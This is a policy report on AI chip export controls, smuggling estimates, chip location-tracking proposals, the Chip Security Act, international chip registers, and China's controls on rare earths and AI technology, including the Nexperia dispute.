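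Nvidia's argument is stronger for countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, whose governments are not trying to replace American chips and could buy from either side. Huawei has few chips to sell them now. If its output grows, strict American licensing could help it find buyers, but generous licensing would make it easier for Chinese companies to rent or divert American chips. Rules on how operators use their chips partly address both risks, since they allow the sale but restrict the operators' customers.

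### China's share of AI computing power

How much these sales matter depends on how much computing power China already has. China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the estimate derived from Epoch AI's figures on smuggling. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world had more than 15 million, which gives China a share of around 13 percent. The share would be about 11 percent if the smuggled amount were at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and about 20 percent if it were at the top, with everything else unchanged.

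The H200 sales look significant but not decisive against a total of 2 million. The roughly 80,000 chips Nvidia sold in one quarter would add 4 percent if they all went to the mainland. Two companies using their full American allowances of 100,000 each would add 10 percent.

These estimates count chips inside China, whoever owns them, so they leave out computing power that Chinese companies own or rent abroad. Technopolis News cites critics who trace up to 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. Nvidia's chips provide about two thirds of the world's AI computing power, so a fifth of its sales would be roughly 13 percent of new capacity, not counting Huawei's chips. The 20 percent is an upper figure from people who favour tighter controls, and revenue is only a rough guide to computing power. But if the true share is even half that, Chinese developers can use considerably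 more computing power than the chips in China provide.

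## Tracking chips after sale and proposals for an international register

AI chips last for years, and after a licensed delivery their owner can resell or move them without the licensing government noticing. Estimates of how many chips have reached China illegally therefore vary widely, and Congress and researchers have proposed ways to track chips after delivery.

### Estimates of diversion

CNAS (2025) made an early detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave figures reported an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. These figures implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate, which also used press reports, was that smugglers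 brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025. A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain, and then someone in China usually resells it, so Epoch AI estimated the total once from diversions and once from resales.

For the first stage, it added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. About nine tenths of this comes from two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia (111,000). Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 could be in China or elsewhere, and Epoch AI allows that none may have been diverted.

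Epoch AI then had to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

total smuggled = chips smuggled in known cases ÷ share of smuggling that is known

Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents reached China. The total smuggled would be 1.5 million if they were a tenth of it, 600,000 if they were a quarter, and about 190,000 if they were 80 percent. Epoch AI considers all of these shares plausible, which is the main reason its range is so wide.

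For resale, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. This method gave a central estimate of 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The two methods are not fully independent because some cases provide evidence for both.

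The table compares the estimates in H100 equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it forward.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

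Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were new Blackwell models. The Financial Times found evidence of a large trade in these chips and reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. Nvidia replied that building data centres with smuggled products makes little technical or financial sense, given the limits on its service and support.

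None of these estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI suggests that smuggling may have slowed since American authorities broke up several large operations, but it doesn't have the data to tell.

### Enforcement

Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so other governments have to act before the chips arrive. The United States has brought the largest known cases.

| Authority | Case | Allegation | Reported outcome |
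|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and employees | Diverting servers worth $2.5 billion | Indictment and Liaw's arrest, March 2026 |
| US Justice Department | A smuggling network | Smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s | Network broken up by December 2025 |
| US Justice Department | A group in Florida | Sending 400 A100s to China, and two further attempts | Further shipments stopped; government seeking forfeiture of 50 H200s |
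| Singapore prosecutors | Three men | Fraud against server suppliers | Charges, February 2025 |

The details of the Florida case come from Fortune (2026), and those of the $160 million network come from *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Courts had ruled on few of the allegations in Epoch AI's database when Epoch published in April 2026. One company, Hao Global, had made a plea deal in a case involving 1,776 H100s.

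Singapore based its case on fraud because it does not generally enforce other countries' export controls. The charge concerns what the men allegedly told suppliers about who would use the servers, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the chips reached China. Malaysia has relied more on permits, and in July 2025 began requiring 30 days' notice before anyone exports or tranships American AI chips. Taiwan still did not treat unauthorised sales to China as a crime in June 2026, so sellers could face very different risks for the same sale in each place.

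### Locating a chip by its response time

Several proposals would have chips report their own location. A satellite positioning signal or an internet address is fairly easy to fake, so researchers prefer to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it.
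3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go to the chip and back, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Signals travel no faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the round trip limits its distance from the server to 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in mainland China would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and a valid reply within 10 milliseconds would rule out that location.

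Real networks make the result less precise. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, cables rarely follow a straight line, and switches add delays. The chip also takes time to sign the message. Suppose a chip is 200 kilometres from the server but the cable between them is 400 kilometres long. The signal takes 4 milliseconds to travel there and back. If switching and signing take another 2 milliseconds, the total is 6, and the measurement shows only that the chip is within 900 kilometres of the server.

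These delays can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may just mean the network is busy. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them. It is harder to confirm that a chip is outside China when it is close to the border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the border, so a chip that replied to a server there within 1 millisecond could still be in China.

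Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would take "a few microseconds longer" to respond. The extra 8,000 kilometres would actually add at least 53 milliseconds to the round trip, a much longer delay that is easier to detect.

The method also depends on the private key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if its owner rented it to a Chinese developer without a required licence.

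Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software for its chips, starting with the Blackwell generation, that estimates their location from the time they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Installation is optional, so smugglers have no reason to use the software, though it can help honest operators keep track of their equipment.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

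The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a later text that Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June. It would require a "chip security mechanism" that lets officials verify whether a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Qualifying mechanisms would include location checks by response time, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and regular statements from a reliable company, such as an American cloud operator, that it can account for all its chips. The Commerce Department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

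The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. This would amount to a national chip register, though it would exclude chips inside the United States.

Congress has softened the bill since 2025. The table compares the June text with the description of the original bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

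| Provision | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exported chips | within 180 days | within 1 year |
| Companies report suspected diversion or tampering | within 180 days | optional for officials to require |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | within 1 year | within 2 years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if officials find them appropriate | required | optional |

The version the committee approved in March still required companies to report suspected diversion. The June text only requires officials to mandate mechanisms consistent with their own recommendations, so a cautious department could require only occasional audits.

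The negotiated defence bill awaiting a vote in Congress includes new requirements for companies to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. They report that the bill's chip measures gained momentum after revelations of an affair between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress he had not shared sensitive information. If the president signed the bill on 20 December and it kept the June timetable, the final rules would be due by 20 December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

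### Security, cost and trust

Any system that answers outside messages gives attackers another target. A software flaw could expose a data centre, and stolen keys would make the location reports worthless. In response, the June text states that it does not direct officials to require kill switches, hardware changes, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban, because officials might still be able to require such features under other powers.

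The direct costs seem small. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government about $12 million, and that companies' costs would stay below the threshold at which federal law treats such a requirement as a major burden. But these estimates exclude sales that American companies might lose if foreign customers distrusted the chips.

That risk is harder to judge. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and the company denied that its chips contained any. Buyers elsewhere may also dislike equipment that reports to an American server, even if the server measures only its distance from the chip and collects nothing about the chip's work. Publishing the software so that buyers can inspect it would help, but would not reassure a government worried about what the United States might require later.

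Supporters think tracking could lead to more exports. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, argues that BIS could then license exports generously without making smuggling easier. The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) presented tracking as a way to allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to foreign partners. The June text asks officials only to recommend such changes, so buyers would accept the checks without a guarantee of easier access.

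Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology have also backed the bill. It could bring them new business.

Rehman argues that the bill is too weak because it calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner might be able to prepare for, rather than surprise visits. Past experience supports this concern. Epoch AI's database lists the chips from a $120 million order as diverted, even though the order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

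### Registers and inspections

An international register would begin at the factory, where there are few sites to cover and no chip has yet been sold. Belfield's proposed *Secure Chips Agreement* would give each advanced chip a unique identity and require companies to report every transfer until the chip was destroyed. If a chip disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible. Sellers would have a reason to check their customers, since they would have to show that they had passed the chip on.

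Belfield suggests that a basic register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The two biggest cases in Epoch AI's database involve Supermicro and Megaspeed, which are not among the six. The register would have recorded Nvidia's sales to them but not what happened to the chips next. To cover such cases, it would also need reports from server makers and smaller cloud companies.

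Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. They could pick entries from the register at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors ask for *m* of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

About 37 percent of the processors that Megaspeed imported were absent from Nvidia's count. If they had left Megaspeed's sites, inspectors who asked to see ten chips chosen at random would have had a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to ask for about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance. Random checks are therefore much better at detecting large diversions than small ones, which suits a policy concerned with large training runs.

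The proposals differ in what the register is for:

| Design | Who inspects | What states or companies declare | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | An international AI agency, with audits of suppliers | Each advanced chip, its transfers and its owner | Participating states stop supplying advanced chips |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | International inspectors | Data centres, the chips in them and, for some agreements, how they are used | Left to the agreement |
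| Barnett's training limit | States, checking one another | All large groups of chips, new production and permitted training | Diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force |

Belfield's design is the least intrusive, because a country that breaks the rules loses future supplies but keeps the chips it has. This penalty would take time to work, but Belfield expects it to be effective because a country could not stay competitive with a stockpile of chips that go out of date within a few years.

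*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors could count the chips in data centres and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. This requires no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into sensitive buildings. Remote location checks would be less intrusive, since a chip could confirm its general location without revealing the exact site. To verify limits on training, inspectors might have to cover data centres with as few as 5,000 chips, because several such centres could train one large model together.

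Barnett makes the most far-reaching proposal, in which states would move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and forbid training above an agreed amount of computing power. If they did not trust the monitoring, they could disconnect the chips and let rivals confirm that the power was off. Each state would also have to convince the others that it had no hidden chips, which is difficult when some chips are in military facilities and others have been smuggled. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of 290,000 H100 equivalents in China would be enough to train several.

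Some researchers propose that chips enforce the rules themselves. Ansari describes Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would stop a chip after a set number of calculations unless it received a new licence. This would work much faster than a trade embargo, but a mistake or a stolen licensing key could shut down computers in hospitals and companies along with those of a country that broke the rules.

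### The comparison with nuclear material

Most of these designs borrow from the control of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept its safeguards. Belfield's AI agency and Secure Chips Agreement would divide the work the same way. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both hard to make and essential to an activity that governments may want to limit.

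The IAEA also offers a realistic standard for security. Its inspectors use seals that show whether someone has opened a container but cannot stop a determined government from opening it. Ansari argues that chips need the same kind of protection, because tampering is much easier to detect than to prevent.

However, the comparison with nuclear safeguards is flawed. Developers can rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet, which is impossible with uranium. Inspectors also can't detect stored chips by their radiation, as they can nuclear material. The IAEA can use fixed thresholds, such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, because the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as training methods improve.

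The most important difference from nuclear weapons is that a violation is harder to reverse. Inspectors can confirm that a country has dismantled a bomb, which contains its nuclear material, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. According to Barnett, the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and no inspector could confirm that a government had deleted every copy. A chip register would therefore have to prevent forbidden training, because detecting it later would be much less useful.

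Nuclear history also suggests that an inspection system would take a long time to build. The IAEA dates from 1957, but governments did not settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies later opposed inspections for biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar worries about their data centres.

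### What is ready

Many of the simplest parts of a chip-tracking system already exist. Chip designers and cloud companies keep sales and billing records, although nobody combines them into a common register. Foundries report to BIS on some of their customers. Physical inspection needs only permission and staff.

Researchers have tested ways to recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites an accuracy of 95 percent across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested these methods against operators who try to disguise their work. Researchers cannot distinguish AI training from, for example, a climate simulation by power use alone.

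Secure counters inside chips are further away. Nvidia's H100 can already count its calculations, but its counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. One alternative is a separate guard processor in a sealed case that monitors everything going in and out of the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. If so, governments would not have to wait for new chips to replace old ones, a wait that accounts for about half of the longest timetable Ansari cites. But someone would still have to find the existing chips and open the machines that contain them.

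The international register, the inspectorate and the agreed penalties remain proposals. The Chip Security Act could provide a national version of the register, but American officials would control it, and other countries might not accept its records as evidence against them.

### China's own factories

Chinese chip production affects all of these plans. Huawei still supplies few of the world's AI chips, but they come from factories that do not report to the United States or its allies, so a register based on TSMC's output would miss them. As Huawei's production grows, a country that lost access to American chips under Belfield's agreement could buy Chinese ones instead. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let officials waive the tracking requirements if enough untracked foreign chips were available to put American companies at an unfair disadvantage.

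Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. An allied agency could track exports and discourage smuggling, but it could not assure anyone that China was keeping to a limit on training. Barnett's plan and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* both need China's participation, with monitors at its chip factories and data centres.

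Existing export controls give China a reason to refuse inspections, because the United States could use accurate figures for SMIC's output of advanced chips to judge how well its restrictions were working and decide which machines to restrict next. China would probably want the controls loosened before it let inspectors in, but the United States would be reluctant to loosen them until it knew the inspectors' findings.

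## China's controls on materials and technology

The United States and its allies make most of the machines and chips in the AI supply chain but buy several of the raw materials from China. Since 2023, China has required export licences for a growing number of these materials. In October 2025 it also claimed authority over some goods that foreign companies make outside China, much as the United States does. A year later it proposed controls on AI technology.

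### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China makes most of the world's silicon metal, but its export controls cover scarcer metals instead, including gallium and germanium. An AI processor needs very little gallium. Most of the gallium in a data centre is in other components, such as chips that convert power and lasers that send data between racks. Chipmakers mix germanium into the silicon of some advanced transistors to make them faster, and optical fibre makers add it to the glass.

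China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Chipmaking depends on them mainly for its machines. Permanent magnets drive the motors that position wafers, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets strong when they get hot. Some deposition machines also use rare earths in sputtering targets, blocks of material that the machine bombards to knock off atoms, which then coat the wafer.

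| Materials | Main uses in the AI supply chain | Chinese rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium | Power and optical chips, some advanced transistors | Licence for every destination; near-total ban on sales to the US suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium | Magnets, sputtering targets, coatings inside etching machines | Licence for every destination |
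| Five more rare earths, including erbium and ytterbium | Lasers and amplifiers for optical fibre | Licence requirement suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) decides on export licences for controlled materials and asks who the buyer is and what the material is for. It introduced the controls for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and added seven rare earths in April 2025.

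In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China said it would in principle refuse all sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). China suspended this ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). During the suspension, American companies such as power-supply makers can apply for gallium licences, but a separate ban on sales to American military users, including missile makers, remains in force.

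Like American controls, China's can be evaded by shipping goods through third countries. While the ban was in force, Reuters found that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

### The 0.1 percent rule

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the United States issued its Affiliates Rule, MOFCOM announced controls on rare earths outside China. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, this was the first time China had required foreign companies to get Chinese licences for trade between other countries. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* identifies Article 49 of China's dual-use export regulations as the legal basis for the controls.

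MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) lists certain rare earth metals, alloys and oxides, and some products that contain them. A company outside mainland China, including one in Taiwan, would need a Chinese licence to export a listed item to another foreign country if any of these conditions applied:

1. The item came from China.
2. A manufacturer abroad made it with Chinese technology for mining, separating or smelting rare earths, making magnets or recycling.
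3. It was a foreign-made sputtering target, magnet or part containing such a magnet, and Chinese rare earths on the list accounted for at least 0.1 percent of its value.

CM Trade Law matches these conditions to the American rules on reexports, foreign direct products and de minimis content. The Chinese threshold is far lower than the usual American one of 25 percent. For a product worth $30,000, about the price of an AI chip, the two thresholds are

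30,000 × 0.001 = $30

30,000 × 0.25 = $7,500

The difference in reach is smaller than it appears from these figures. The American test counts the value of whole components, while the Chinese one counts only the listed rare earths inside them, which are usually cheap. At an assumed price of $500 a kilogram, $30 buys 60 grams, far more than the thin films on a chip could contain. A chip is also neither a magnet nor a sputtering target, so it isn't on the notice's list of products.

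The notice is inconsistent on this point, however. It includes a declaration, which sellers must pass on to their customers, that extends the 0.1 percent test to any product that can be used independently. On that reading, complete machines and servers could need licences if they contained enough of the listed metals.

The rule would have had more effect on suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Suppose a Japanese company makes a $10,000 motor whose magnets contain $100 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Because the dysprosium is worth 1 percent of the motor's price, the company would need a Chinese licence to send the motor to a toolmaker in the Netherlands. If the toolmaker put 50 of these motors in a $200 million machine, the dysprosium would be worth $5,000, or 0.0025 percent of the machine's price. That is well below the threshold for a licence, but the toolmaker could not build the machine without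 the motors.

MOFCOM would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, and for companies on its control lists and their subsidiaries in which the parent held at least 50 percent. It would decide case by case on applications connected with:

- logic chips of 14 nanometres or below
- memory chips with 256 or more layers
- the equipment and materials for making either
- AI research with potential military uses

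The first category includes all leading AI processors. The second covers flash memory, which stores data, but not high-bandwidth memory. TSMC's suppliers could therefore have needed Chinese approval for sputtering targets, and the notice does not explain how officials would decide. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) objects that the October controls cover many commercial goods regardless of whether they have any security use.

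### A suspension in two-month steps

China suspended the rule before most of it took effect. The part on goods of Chinese origin applied from 9 October 2025, but the parts on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December. On 7 November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, MOFCOM suspended six of its October announcements, including this one, for a year. Xinhua's *China suspends some rare earths, lithium battery export control measures* (2025) gives the end date as 10 November 2026.

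The day before that deadline, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in a short statement without further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. Global Trade Alert's database entry *China* now lists 11 January as the day the 0.1 percent rule begins. No foreign company has yet had to apply for a licence under the 0.1 percent test, so it is unknown how MOFCOM would check the contents of a motor that never enters China.

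MOFCOM says the rule protects national security and interests. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the latest suspension of the gallium ban showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Global Rift calls the short extension of the rare earth suspension "a reminder of who holds the switch". The timing favours Global Rift's interpretation, because China has tied its broadest controls to the progress of trade talks. But China kept the ban on American military users throughout the truce, which suggests that the controls also have a security purpose.

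The truce is limited. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), from the Japanese export control centre CISTEC, describes five countermeasures that China took in August 2026 against American import restrictions. The countermeasures included tighter controls on drone parts and sanctions on seven American companies. If Congress passes the MATCH Act in December, China will have an obvious reason to let the rare earth rule take effect in January.

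### The dispute over Nexperia

The dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia has shown how much damage two governments can do when each controls part of a company. Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple components, many of which cost a few cents. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and makes most of its wafers in Europe. About 70 percent of its shipments came from a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia's owner is Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company that the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024.

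On 29 September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the US restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency supply law to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. It feared that Nexperia's chief executive, the Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption from the US restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

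China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese units and their subcontractors from exporting finished components. Later that month the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Carmakers use hundreds of these components in a vehicle and have to test any replacement, so the shortage spread quickly. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada.

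In November China began exempting components for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order. The shortage eased, but Nexperia remained divided. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the court ruling was still in force and the Dutch side was still withholding wafers. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026.

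The Chinese and Dutch governments agreed in July to leave a settlement to the companies (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). There is little sign of one. In October, Nexperia complained that it could not get financial information about its own Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*).

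The Dutch and Chinese governments could each stop production, but neither could keep the whole company running alone. The Dutch authorities controlled the headquarters in Nijmegen and the wafers, while China controlled the plant in Dongguan that turned most of those wafers into products. Wingtech legally owned the European factories but did not control them, and the Dutch court's ruling did not give the headquarters control of the Dongguan plant.

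Nexperia's Chinese side has since found other wafers. Its top executive said in August that it had begun mass production on 300-millimetre wafers less than 11 months after the cutoff, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. That is plausible for simple components, which many Chinese factories can make, but a company that lost access to TSMC's AI processors would have no comparable substitute. Samsung and SK Hynix are more exposed than TSMC to a split like Nexperia's because more of their production is in China.

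### The proposal on AI technologies

China also controls the export of technology, through a catalogue separate from its lists of goods. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the catalogue bans exports of "prohibited" technologies and requires official approval for exports of "restricted" ones.

On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Models trained on a less sensitive category, "important data", would be restricted regardless of size,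 according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

The draft's hardware entries include large computing clusters and the design of AI chips whose dies sit side by side on a layer of silicon (2.5D) or are stacked (3D). Earlier in 2026, officials asked companies whether TSMC and other foreign firms should be barred from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The draft may be a way to impose such a ban, because a Chinese designer has to send its design abroad before TSMC can make the chip.

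The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, lists several:

- Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.
- Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be outside the controls.
- New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, as would Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

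The public consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said in October that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration.

MOFCOM says it has revised the catalogue routinely since 2001 and that the changes target no country. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) also gives the ministry's security argument, that people could use AI to write malicious code and attack critical infrastructure. Western observers put more weight on rivalry with the United States. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), the trade specialist Wendy Cutler takes the proposal as a sign that the truce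 is fragile and warns that Washington may retaliate. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, points out that export controls usually aren't bans.

MOFCOM's security argument explains the entries on agents and sensitive data fairly well, but not the ones on chip design. CSET's comment on an earlier revision may fit those better. CSET interpreted that revision's new controls on battery technology as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in that field. China does not lead in AI chips, but it may now have designs it wants to keep.

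### Obeying American and Chinese law

A company can usually obey two export control systems at once, because most of their rules forbid sales and few require them. But it loses more business when more governments must approve a sale. If a Dutch machine contained an American chip and enough Chinese rare earths, the seller might need permission from three governments, and a refusal by any one would stop the sale. If each government approved 80 percent of applications and decided independently, all three would approve only about 51 percent of the sales (0.8³).

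The AI proposal could create such overlaps for Chinese developers. To train a restricted model in Malaysia, a developer might need Chinese approval to send its technology there, while the owner of the data centre it rented would need an American licence for the chips. If both governments barred TSMC from making AI chips to Chinese designs, it could comply with both simply by declining the orders, and the designers would have to rely on SMIC.

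When a company applies for a licence, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) might ask what a foreign machine does and who will use it. The United States controls exports of detailed technical information about advanced chipmaking, so the company could need an American licence to answer.

A company cannot obey two governments when one punishes it for following the other's orders. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out a foreign government's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against them. *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Wingtech uses the same phrase in its claim for 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion) from Nexperia and other defendants. Nexperia could hardly have ignored a Dutch court, and American regulations also do not excuse violations on the grounds that foreign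 law required them.

China has begun to use other powers against foreign regulators. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen, reports that the justice ministry in August declared parts of an EU subsidy investigation into the online retailer JD.com to be improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. A similar finding against BIS could make it illegal under Chinese law for a chip company to hand over records held in China. Companies that only study chips can also face restrictions. In October 2025 China added TechInsights, which had found TSMC's dies in a Huawei processor, to its list of unreliable entities.

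Companies deal with these risks in several ways. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (Jones Day, 2025) advises multinationals to check their sourcing, manufacturing and distribution and obtain the licences they need. Some companies instead remove the content that brings a product under foreign law. YMTC began replacing American technology in 2019, and a motor maker could likewise replace Chinese dysprosium if allied efforts to develop other sources succeed.

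A company can also run separate supply chains for China and the rest of the world, so that an order from one government stops only one of them. Nexperia's Chinese arm now works more or less this way, though the company did not plan it. A company can afford to duplicate a packaging plant for cheap transistors, but doing the same for AI chips would require a second advanced foundry. A company that can't build one generally obeys the government that could do it more harm. For TSMC, that government is the United States, because TSMC needs American machines and earns most of its revenue from American customers.

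## International agreements on the security of chip supply

Because export controls can't make a supplier deliver, governments that worry about running short of chips, machines or materials have begun to make agreements meant to keep these goods moving between friendly countries. Members may invest together in factories and mines, warn each other of shortages, and adopt common security standards so that they are willing to share sensitive technology.

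Every AI chip must go through each production step, so an agreement on chip supply raises output only if it adds supply at the scarcest step. Suppose a group of countries has enough gallium for 100 chips a day, enough memory for 90 and enough packaging for 60. A new memory plant would not raise output, while a plant that could package 20 more chips a day would raise it to 80. Members therefore need to compare stocks and capacity before they spend money, but companies often treat those figures as trade secrets.

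Compliance is also harder to get. A customs officer can hold a shipment that lacks a licence, but few governments can order a company to build a factory that would lose money. Most have to offer subsidies, threaten tariffs or attach conditions to aid.

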